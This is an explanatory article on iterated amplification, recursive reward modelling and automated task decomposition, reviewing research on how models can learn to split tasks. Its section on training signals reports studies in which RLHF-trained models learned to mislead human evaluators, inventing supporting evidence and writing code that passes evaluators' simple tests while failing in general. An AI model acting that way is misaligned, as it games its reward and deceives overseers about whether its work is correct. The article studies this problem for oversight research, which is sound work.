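# Automated task decomposition in recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification

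## How amplification and recursive reward modelling work

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. In autumn 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei at OpenAI proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Both methods depend on decomposition, which is splitting a hard task into subtasks, and recombination, which is turning the subtasks' results into a result for the whole task. The decomposer, which chooses the subtasks, is a person in the original proposals. Automated task decomposition gives that job to a trained model.

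### Training signals and reward models

Developers can train a system on a task only if they have a training signal, which is a measure of how well the system is doing. It might be a set of correct labels to match or a numerical reward to maximise. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the amplification paper, sorts tasks by where the signal can come from. Sometimes a program can compute it, for example by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. More often a person has to supply it, for example by labelling images or judging how well a system performed. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for any one person to do or judge. Someone could build the transit system and see how it turns out, but each data point would take about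 ten years.

When developers use human judgement to train a model, they rarely ask a person about every output, because training involves far more outputs than people could read. Instead, they train a reward model on a sample of human judgements to score behaviour, then use its scores to train another model. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first take a language model that can follow questions, then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well.

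The reward model usually learns from comparisons. A person sees two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns them scores r(a) and r(b), and training adjusts the scores until they predict the picks as well as possible under a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A lead of one point means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. A statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that only the gap between scores matters. Adding a hundred to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The reward model therefore estimates which answers people prefer and by how much, but doesn't separately check whether those answers are right.

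That is harmless as long as people prefer right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people often can't tell which answers are right. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave evaluators three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct. After RLHF, evaluators approved the outputs more often (by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up), but correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that failed in general but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. People could do these tasks without a time limit, and had supplied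 the correct answers that way. Limiting evaluators' time is a fair way to simulate tasks that are too hard for people to judge, but it leaves open how bad the problem gets when more time wouldn't help.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and that in a simulated marketplace it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false more common.

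One way around these problems is to train on tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes this as the newest type of post-training, and it works well on such tasks but doesn't help with others. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the difficult ones "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Their main example is deciding whether a body of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. More human feedback won't help with such a task, because people's approval of an answer doesn't indicate that it is correct. One leading proposal is to split the task into parts that people can supervise, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing schemes can correctly recombine the parts when the evidence in them is correlated.

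### Iterated amplification

Call the person H and the model X. H can consult several copies of X, and Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and the copies. In their question-answering version, one round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
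3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. Supervised learning adjusts X so that, given Q alone, it produces A.

Then the round repeats, with the improved X answering the subquestions. Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification: together, H and the copies should answer better than one copy would alone. Step 4 is the distillation, which trains a single fast model to reproduce the output of a larger and slower system. (To spare H the labour, the 2018 implementation also trained a "human predictor" to imitate H's part in steps 1 to 3.)

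At the start, X answers at random, so its help is useless. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for X, and X learns to copy those answers too. As this repeats, H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them.

One of the five toy problems in the paper shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The task is to find where a given item ends up after 64 items are shuffled 32 times in the same fixed way. The decomposer asks where the item is after 16 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more. In symbols, σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)). Each question about 16 shuffles splits into two about 8, and so on down to a single shuffle, which anyone can look up. The model being trained, X, first learns to answer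 questions about two shuffles, then four, then eight. On all five problems, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, which X never saw. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

In a realistic example, the root task, at the top of the tree of subtasks, is to decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A model trained to imitate people's judgments would copy judgments that may be far from the best available, and real outcomes take a decade to observe. So the human, H, asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.

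These questions split again. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders each design serves well or badly, on capacity and likely ridership, and on things like delays and average speeds. Cost depends on construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and on how to weigh spending now against spending later. Estimating construction cost means finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. The recursion depth is the number of levels between the root task and the smallest subtasks.

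When the root question comes up, H asks X only the top few subquestions instead of working through the whole tree. X can answer "which design costs less?" directly because earlier rounds trained it on answers to cost questions, which H had assembled from answers about construction and maintenance. Each round goes down one level of the tree. The finished model does not have to follow the tree's structure in its own reasoning and may reach the same answers in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

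H applies their values when combining subanswers, because no formula determines how many minutes of waiting time are worth a million in savings, or which risks a city should accept. X is supposed to learn these judgements from how H combines the subanswers, while also learning the facts.

According to OpenAI's companion piece, the approach works only if a person can identify clear smaller components within a piece of the task and can do the very smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The decomposability assumption is the broader claim that the tasks of interest split into parts that are each easier to do or to judge. Christiano and colleagues require little of the split. It can be wasteful and slow, and X can still learn from ten copies working together if they do only 10% better than one. They expect real tasks to meet this requirement because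 human organisations often outperform individuals, though that analogy is contested.

If everything goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have said. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes the idealised form of such a team as a person with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer if they had the machine too. HCH is therefore an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Nobody could build it, so it serves as an ideal to approximate.

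### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model and tries to improve the human judgements it learns from. The user first trains an agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modelling on a task simple enough to judge without help. A(1) then helps the user to judge the work of a more capable agent, A(2), on a broader task, and the reward model for A(2) learns from these assisted judgements. In general, A(k−1) helps the user to evaluate A(k). It can, for example, summarise large amounts of data, find background information, interpret the internals of A(k), or solve a subproblem that the user has separated out.

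Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Rewarding the agent is slow, because somebody has to read an entire novel before scoring it. Assistants therefore do part of the reading. They summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user scores the novel using their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces far less text. Most educated people could do them, so people can also judge whether an assistant has done them well, and can train the assistants by reward modelling too. The jobs must together cover every aspect of the book, because the agent writing it may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

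The scheme rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a graph that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for a whole class of such problems (the conjecture that P and NP differ). The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer takes as much work as giving it, but Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but less obviously so for the persuasive, incorrect arguments that Wen and colleagues' models learned to write.

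The same analogy shows what the recursion is meant to add. Let φ(x) mean "the user approves plan x". Ordinary reward modelling looks for an x that makes φ(x) true. If an assistant names the plan's biggest weakness, y, before the user judges it, the planning agent needs a plan that the user would still approve after hearing any weakness the assistant could raise: ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Each further level of assistance adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", which brings a harder class of problems within reach. This assumes ideal play at every level, which trained agents will not achieve.

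It also assumes that help makes people better judges. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs, but that they relied on it too much when it displayed its own label, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

A larger test is more worrying. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 questions, chosen so that both people and models would often get them wrong. Unaided committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Some raters then had help from a model, which either offered three candidate answers with reasons or broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of. Overall accuracy hardly changed,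 at 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. On the questions the AI got wrong, however, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. These comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the drop, but the drop matters because an overseer is there to catch the AI's mistakes. Recursive reward modelling may have the same problem, since Leike and colleagues allow the assistant and the agent under evaluation to share parameters or even to be copies of one model, and the two could then easily have the same weaknesses.

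### Splitting the task and splitting its evaluation

Recursive reward modelling and amplification look alike, and readers confused them from the start. When *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced DeepMind's recursive reward modelling proposal on the forum LessWrong, an anonymous commenter tried to illustrate it with an agent that might find 1+2+3+4 by asking for 1+2, asking for 3+4, and adding the results. Jan Leike, the proposal's lead author, replied that this was an example of amplification. In recursive reward modelling, the agent doing the task does not split it up. "Decomposition only happens on the evaluation of A1's task," he wrote, where A1 is the agent being evaluated.

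The difference is clearer in the novel example than in the transit example, where comparing two designs is already an act of evaluation. Under amplification, H would ask copies of X for a plot outline, a cast of characters and a draft of each chapter, and would assemble the book from their answers. X would then learn to produce that book in one step. Under recursive reward modelling, the agent writes the novel by whatever means it finds, and only the evaluation of the novel is divided up.

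| | Iterated amplification (question-answering version) | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the person splits | The task | The evaluation of the finished work |
| What recombination produces | An answer | A judgement, which trains a reward model |
| How the next model learns | By reproducing the answer | By maximising the reward model's score |
| What has to be easier | Each part, compared with the whole | Judging the work, compared with producing it |

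Leike and colleagues see a trade-off between imitating the way an expert reasons and letting an agent search freely for whatever scores well. Imitation should produce agents that people can understand and trust more readily, but it may not be economically competitive. The advantage in trust looks smaller when distillation is used, because the trained X need not reason the way H did.

The names add to the confusion because recursive reward modelling can itself count as iterated amplification. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that combines any procedure for making an agent more capable with any procedure for training an efficient agent from a stronger expert. The output of each procedure feeds into the other. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fits this framework, although he understood that Leike and colleagues had arrived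 at it mostly independently. Their paper also calls it an instance of iterated amplification. In the 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications X would maximise a reward learned from Amplify^H(X) rather than simply copy its answers. The table therefore contrasts recursive reward modelling with the question-answering version of amplification, the only version that Christiano and colleagues tested.

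Both papers describe ways that AI agents could take over decomposition from the human. Christiano and colleagues note that once the agent X is sophisticated enough, the human H might delegate even finding a useful subquestion. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split an evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out.

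## What changes when a model makes the split

Christiano and colleagues thought that finding a useful subquestion "might be delegated" once X is sophisticated. This is only part of H's job, so a model could take over some of the job and leave the rest to a person.

### The decisions in a split

Whoever decomposes a task has to decide four things:

- whether to split the task or do it directly
- which subtasks to create
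- what information to pass on with each subtask
- how to combine the results.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) presents task decomposition as a short program. The program takes a task and a list of the subtasks answered so far. One function returns either a new subtask or a signal that no more subtasks are needed. If it returns a subtask, the program runs itself on that subtask, adds the answer to the list and repeats the process. Otherwise, a second function uses the list to answer the task. Subtasks come one at a time so that each can depend on earlier answers. A learned model could serve as either function or both.

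Splitting a task does not always improve results. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent with three general-purpose systems that divide work among several agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the single agent completed 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while the three systems completed between 67.5% and 71.5%. On a set of everyday tasks, two of the systems scored higher than the single agent (59.9 and 65.9, against 53.6), and the third scored slightly lower.

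One explanation uses a graph of how the steps of a task depend on each other. Each step is a point, with an arrow to every later step that needs its result. A good place to split the task is at an arrow whose removal leaves two unconnected pieces, because only one result then has to pass between agents. Tasks with few such arrows suit a single agent. Nobody can draw the whole graph until the work is over, so a decomposer has to guess where to split.

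Software can restrain a model that splits tasks too often. *LCM* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent can delegate only if it states what work it is handing over and what it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the request and instructs the subagent to do the work itself. This prevents endless delegation, but the subagent can still delegate badly.

Poorly chosen subtasks waste effort or leave gaps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides research questions among subagents. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. How much a better decomposer helps will depend on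 the task. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model splits household tasks into stages that guide a robot's training. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B cut the robot's success rate from 49.1% to 45.7%, a fairly small loss.

The information given with each subtask also matters. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent sees its assigned task but never the original problem, and the delegating agent sees only the subagent's report, so each agent has less to read. Ought, a non-profit that studied decomposition with human participants, also had a safety reason for isolating the pieces. In a 2018 talk, it proposed giving each piece to a different person for perhaps 15 minutes, so that no one could build up hidden understanding and all the reasoning would be on record. However, someone who sees only one piece may misread it.

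Combining the results of subtasks seems to be a separate skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on chains of operations, where a model has to use each result in the next step. Training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on chains, but training on chains largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. The experiments tested one model working through a chain, not a decomposer with several helpers, but they count against the assumption that a system that does each subtask well will also do the whole task well.

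### Five ways to choose the subtasks

The decomposer can be a fixed rule, a model that imitates people, a model that follows a prompt, a model trained on results, or a pair of models in which one proposes splits and the other criticises them. Real systems often mix these. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular hybrid in which people write the outline and a language model fills in the details.

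In Wu and colleagues' study, a fixed rule was enough to break down the task of summarising whole books. The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words, but the GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three rounds of combining. With each piece of text, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some of the story so far. The model was trained only to summarise and did not choose how to split the text.

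People supervised individual summaries rather than whole books. They wrote examples for the model to copy, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of amplification with a fixed decomposition. It also counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are treated as help for the person judging the higher-level ones.

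The researchers tested the result on 40 popular books published in 2020, too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

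Those scores are now of historical interest. By 2025, Anthropic's research agent could take in 200,000 tokens, so a novel of that length no longer had to be cut up to fit. The rule's faults remain more relevant than the scores. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A decomposer that could ask "her hand for what?" might have avoided the mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that learned decomposition could ease some of these problems, but probably not all. If a novel builds up resentment through dozens of small hints, each may be too minor for any chapter summary, and the theme never reaches the final summary. Wu and colleagues also left open whether a model could learn to decompose hard real-world tasks.

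Imitation replaces the rule with a model of how people split tasks, as the human predictor did in the 2018 amplification experiments. Ought similarly proposed recording what people do when they work on an open-ended question (reply, take notes, ask a subquestion) and training a model to do the same. A model can also learn to imitate another model. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) starts by training its decomposer, which splits up tasks on websites, to reproduce splits that another model wrote, so any human judgement in those splits is second-hand.

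Prompting is the simplest option, because a general-purpose language model can already propose splits. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, finds that Codex CLI lets the model choose when to create a subagent, what to assign it and when to collect the results. The software limits only the depth of delegation. Anthropic's lead agent makes all four decisions, guided by a prompt that matches effort to the question. Simple fact-finding gets one agent, and complex research may get more than ten. This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and on another benchmark token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it well. Yang and colleagues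 warn that models may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones.

Developers can instead reward a decomposer when its splits lead to good results. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with questions whose answers are known. Leike and colleagues suggested the last option, a proposer and a critic, for splitting evaluations.

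### Where the objective comes from

When a person does the splitting, their values come along with their splits. The argument that automation puts this at risk has four premises:

1. Amplification and recursive reward modelling exist for tasks that have no external measure of success.
2. Without such a measure, the objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies.
3. A learned decomposer has to get a training signal from somewhere.
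4. Every available signal has a gap. Imitation preserves the person's values only as far as it generalises to new tasks. Training on results requires the measure that these tasks lack. A critic needs a training signal too.

If all of this is right, a learned decomposer either relies on human judgement somewhere less visible or pursues an objective that nobody chose.

Christiano and colleagues accept that an external measure of quality is missing. If there were one, they write, nobody would need a human to propose splits, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. But some tasks do have a measure, even if it is too slow to use in training. In the book study, people could read the whole book and judge the summary, but the human time needed for 100,000 judgements on small pieces would have covered 2,000 books at most. Testing on 40 books was still practical, and developers could use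 a similarly slow measure to check a decomposer that they had trained by other means. For the transit system, the measure exists but takes ten years to become available. For the question of whether an AI system is safe, there may be no usable measure at all. The premise that the measure is missing is therefore fully true of only some tasks, although those are the tasks for which people most need these schemes.

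The second premise comes almost word for word from Christiano and colleagues, who write that "the objective is implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". Since the person's values enter mainly when they combine the subanswers or, in recursive reward modelling, judge the finished work, choosing subtasks might seem purely technical.

A split also shapes the objective, largely through what it leaves out, because it determines what the human evaluator, H, gets to weigh. Suppose a decomposer never asks which groups of riders each transit design would serve badly. H may care a great deal about those riders, but no subanswer mentions them. H might notice the gap at the top of the tree, where the list of questions is short, but it is much harder to notice further down. In the book summarization study, people rated each summary against the text the model had received, which at higher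 levels meant other summaries. Someone could therefore give full marks to a summary of a book's second half without any way of knowing that an important character had been dropped two levels below.

Anthropic's account suggests that the third premise holds even for prompted models, which nobody need train specifically to decompose. Its developers studied how skilled people do research and wrote those strategies into the system's prompts. They then used a language model to score the system's reports against a rubric covering accuracy, completeness and source quality, and had people test the system too. The testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms to academic papers and personal blogs, so the developers added guidance about sources. Human judgement shaped this decomposer at every stage, but through prompt revisions rather than training examples. Whatever the model had already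 learned about dividing up work came from its earlier training and is harder to inspect. A fixed rule needs no training signal, but only because its designer has already chosen how to split the task.

The fourth premise contains three claims, which are not equally strong. The worry about imitation is serious. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on simple examples can stay aligned on more complex ones, but also argues that human decomposition is itself hard to scale to complex tasks. If people don't know how to split a task well, the model has no good decomposition to imitate, however well it generalises. Ought pointed out that an imitator also has to recognise when it can't predict what a person would do, because even a low rate of confident mistakes can cascade when one action leads to another. In 2018, Ought found it hard to predict human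 judgements at all. Models have improved enormously since then, but predicting people more accurately doesn't help with tasks that people would split badly.

When developers can't measure whether an answer is correct, they can still train a decomposer on results in two ways. They can train it on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them, though this has to be tested. Or they can treat human approval of the final answer as the result. The decomposer then learns to produce splits that lead to answers people like, and Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that approval can be a poor guide to correctness.

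The claim about critics is the weakest of the three. A critic does need a signal, because someone has to decide whether the omission it points out matters, but that judgement may be fairly easy. A person who would never have thought to ask about night-shift workers can see at once that a transit plan should consider them.

Ought's talk also described an option that the argument overlooks, in which a person turns the choice of split into a subquestion, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" A second subquestion then asks for the result of applying that approach. In an amplification scheme, X would learn to answer the question about approaches as it learns to answer any other, from H working with copies of X. This is probably the most natural reading of Christiano and colleagues' remark about delegating subquestions. The training signal is still human judgement, but people would assess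 approaches instead of inventing them. That helps if a good approach is easier to recognise than to find, and recursive reward modelling makes the same assumption about finished work. The argument's four premises don't show that this assumption is false.

### What people could keep

One reply is that people can let a model choose the subtasks and still recombine the results themselves, since most of the value judgements are in that step. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest something similar. They expect highly subjective tasks to need a person to specify the values, and they want decomposers to mark some subtasks for humans.

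Having people do the recombining would protect a good deal, but there is too much of it for them to do it all. A single book in Wu and colleagues' study needed more than 20 combining steps. Value judgements also arise below the top of the tree. Two levels down in the transit example, somebody has to weigh disruption to the city against the cost of construction. People could do the final recombination, check a sample of the others and leave the rest to a model that imitates them, but then the doubts about imitation would apply again. Christiano and colleagues expect X to help with recombination eventually. And a person who only recombines can't weigh a consideration that the split left out.

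Another reply is that only some subtasks need delegating, and many of those are harmless. It doesn't much matter who decides how to break up "what did comparable tram lines cost to build?", as long as the answer is right. Tomašev and colleagues turn this into a rule called "contract-first decomposition". A system may delegate a subtask only if something can verify the output precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits the subtask again, until each piece can be checked with an available method such as unit tests or formal proofs.

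This reply reduces the problem, because a decomposer has less room to introduce its own objective when every piece has a clear right answer. But some questions, such as which risks a city should accept, don't become checkable when split into smaller ones. Correct answers to every piece also don't show that the task was split into the right pieces. Someone still has to decide which subtasks are safe to hand over, and if the model decides, it has taken over one of the more important judgements in the scheme.

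The last reply is that the quality of a split may become measurable later. Leike and colleagues suggest that feedback on a proposed split could come from "downstream real-world outcomes" instead of from a critic. That seems practical for work whose results appear within days. For example, a developer could record how a model divided up a series of software projects and see which projects failed.

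Learning from outcomes works much less well when the delays are longer. A transit planner's decomposer that got one data point per decade would learn almost nothing. Even when an outcome arrives, it is hard to trace back to the split. A transit line might lose money because of a missing question, a bad forecast in one subanswer, poor judgement in combining the subanswers, or a recession. Leike and colleagues also note that some outcomes are so harmful that an agent has to avoid them, and a decomposer can't learn about those by waiting for them to happen.

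## Learning to split tasks from human examples

A decomposer can be trained to imitate people without waiting for real-world outcomes. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained one, the human predictor H', so that the person H would not have to help answer every training question. Recent systems use much the same method, but often imitate a stronger model instead of a person.

### The human predictor

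Four processes run at the same time during training:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and a program records each exchange as a transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Q₁ to Qₖ are H's subquestions, A₁ to Aₖ are X's replies, and A is H's final answer to Q.
2. H' learns to predict H's entries in the transcripts, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H' takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions. A program stores each question with its final answer.
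4. X learns to produce those answers from the questions alone.

X therefore learns from H only indirectly, through H'. H' chooses the subquestions and combines the subanswers. It picks each new subquestion after reading the answers so far, as H did.

H' needs retraining because it has to predict how H reacts to X's answers, and those answers change as X learns. In one of the toy problems, the task is to find the distance between two points in a network. If the points are not neighbours, H asks X for the first stop on the route and checks whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark. If it is, H asks for the remaining distance and adds one. Early in training X guesses at random, so many transcripts end in a question mark, and later few do. An H' trained only on early transcripts would see few examples of H using good answers, while one trained only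 on late transcripts would learn little about handling bad ones. H therefore keeps producing new transcripts throughout training. The researchers also had H' consult an average of recent versions of X, which made its answers change more gradually.

### The 13th power, worked by hand

The shuffling problem shows how little H' may have to learn. Suppose that a shuffle σ moves whatever is in place 1 to place 5, and likewise 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, and 3 to 1. Where does an item that starts in place 1 end up after 13 shuffles? In symbols, the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H' uses the rule for odd numbers, σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))), and the transcript goes like this:

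- Q₁: what is σ⁶(1)? A₁: 5.
- Q₂: what is σ⁶(5)? A₂: 2.
- Q₃: what is σ(2)? A₃: 8.
- A: 8.

X answers the questions about six shuffles. A program looks up the answer to the question about a single shuffle, so that answer is always correct. X answers that σ⁶(1) is 5 because it has already trained on answers that H' built by applying σ³ twice, with σ³(1) = 8 and σ³(8) = 5. σ³(1) comes from three lookups, which go from 1 to 5 to 2 to 8.

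The full tree contains 13 lookups, as many as following the item one shuffle at a time, so splitting alone does not reduce the work. The saving comes from X, because H' needs only three questions once X has learned to compute the sixth power.

H' receives only the question and the subanswers, not the whole shuffle. The number of shuffles is written in binary, where 13 is 1101, 6 is 110 and 3 is 11. H' halves the number, rounding down, by deleting the last digit, which also determines whether an extra single step is needed. The same rule works for every shuffle. X has the harder task of tracing an arbitrary shuffle of up to 64 items through as many as 63 repetitions.

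### Is splitting cheaper to learn than solving?

The 2018 results suggest that H' can learn to split tasks from relatively few examples. A hand-coded algorithm played the part of H on all five toy problems, and H' needed between 6,000 queries to it (for evaluating chains of variable definitions) and 24,000 (for shortest paths). Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for the same problems. The expert therefore did roughly a thousandth of the work, but the total computation per question roughly doubled, because producing each training answer took between three and ten calls to both H' and X.

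Christiano and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for real tasks, because splitting a task with X's help is easier than solving it without X. But their experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits people would make. Even if splitting a task is easier than solving it, a model may still need many examples to learn how. The rule for shuffles can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has a comparable rule for how an experienced planner breaks up the choice between two transit systems.

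Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, tested the claim with language models. They used a two-step system in which one model splits the question and another solves it. They trained one copy of the student, Vicuna-13B, to imitate the subquestions of the teacher, GPT-3.5, which is a much stronger model. They trained another copy to imitate the teacher's answers, then swapped each copy into the system separately. The scores below are for school-level maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about passages of text (DROP).

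| Splits the question | Solves it | Maths problems | Text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Untrained student | Teacher | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Trained student | Teacher | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| Teacher | Untrained student | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| Teacher | Trained student | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The trained student could replace the teacher as splitter with almost no loss of accuracy, but not as solver. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because on the maths problems the untrained student already split nearly as well as the teacher and had little to learn. Training the solver, by contrast, added 21 points. The text questions are better evidence, because training closed most of the gap in splitting and made solving worse. But part of the solver's trouble came from the format of its training examples, which led it to give the answer to a subquestion as the final answer.

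The student's skill at splitting also seemed to carry over to new kinds of question. A splitter trained on the text questions, using only splits that had led to correct answers, scored 63.2 on the maths problems, compared with 62.9 for the untrained student and 65.1 for the teacher. A splitter trained on maths scored 51.1 on the text questions, about halfway between the untrained student and the teacher. Solvers transferred far worse, scoring 11.3 on maths and 8.0 on text.

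Wu, Bai and colleagues' explanation is that splitting a question, unlike solving it, mostly doesn't require knowledge. Anyone who understands the question "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" can see that it calls for two ages and a comparison, even without knowing either age. But many splits do require knowledge. A decomposer has to know something about who travels at night to ask how a transit plan treats night-shift workers. The researchers also suggest that splitting is easy to copy but hard to discover, much as a theorem is easier to learn in class than to discover. If so, splitting is easy to learn by imitation only when somebody already splits the task well.

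### Close copies that don't work

Imitation training rewards a model for matching its examples, but a split that closely matches an example can still be useless. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that write programs to turn one list of numbers into another. A decomposer predicts what the list should look like after the next step, and a separate solver writes the code for that step.

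In one example, the input is [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and the reference solution starts by subtracting 2 from every number, which gives [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained by imitation predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so the training penalty is small. But the two 1s in the input have become 0 and −1, and no operation available to the solver can do that, so it cannot complete the subtask.

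The researchers compared this imitator with a decomposer that they also rewarded for making the solver's work easier. The imitator matched the reference step 79.2% of the time and the other decomposer 31.7%. But the imitator's system solved fewer tasks, 66.5% against 73.6%. On programs longer than any in training, it solved 33.3% against 40.7%. The two did equally well on text-editing tasks where the fixed order of the steps left no choice of split.

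The reference splits themselves worked well. The solver completed 94.7% of the tasks when the researchers gave it the reference steps directly, so a perfect imitator would have easily beaten both decomposers. Most of the imitator's shortfall came from its small errors. Still, on about 63 of every 2,000 tasks, the solver failed with the reference steps but succeeded with the other decomposer's steps. The best split therefore depends partly on the solver, and Zenkner and colleagues note that their decomposer needs retraining whenever the solver changes.

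Iterated amplification has the same problem, because its solver, X, changes constantly. A person who watches X improve can start to give it larger subtasks, and H' can learn to do the same from new transcripts. If H' learned only from a fixed collection of old splits, it would keep splitting tasks for a weaker X.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers

The 2018 experiments hardly tested H' on questions unlike its examples. The shuffling problem uses only the 62 exponents from 2 to 63, and 7,000 queries were enough to show H' each of them several times, so it could have memorised all 62 splits. A model that had done so would give the same answers on the training questions as one that had learned to delete the last binary digit, but only the second would succeed on the 100th power.

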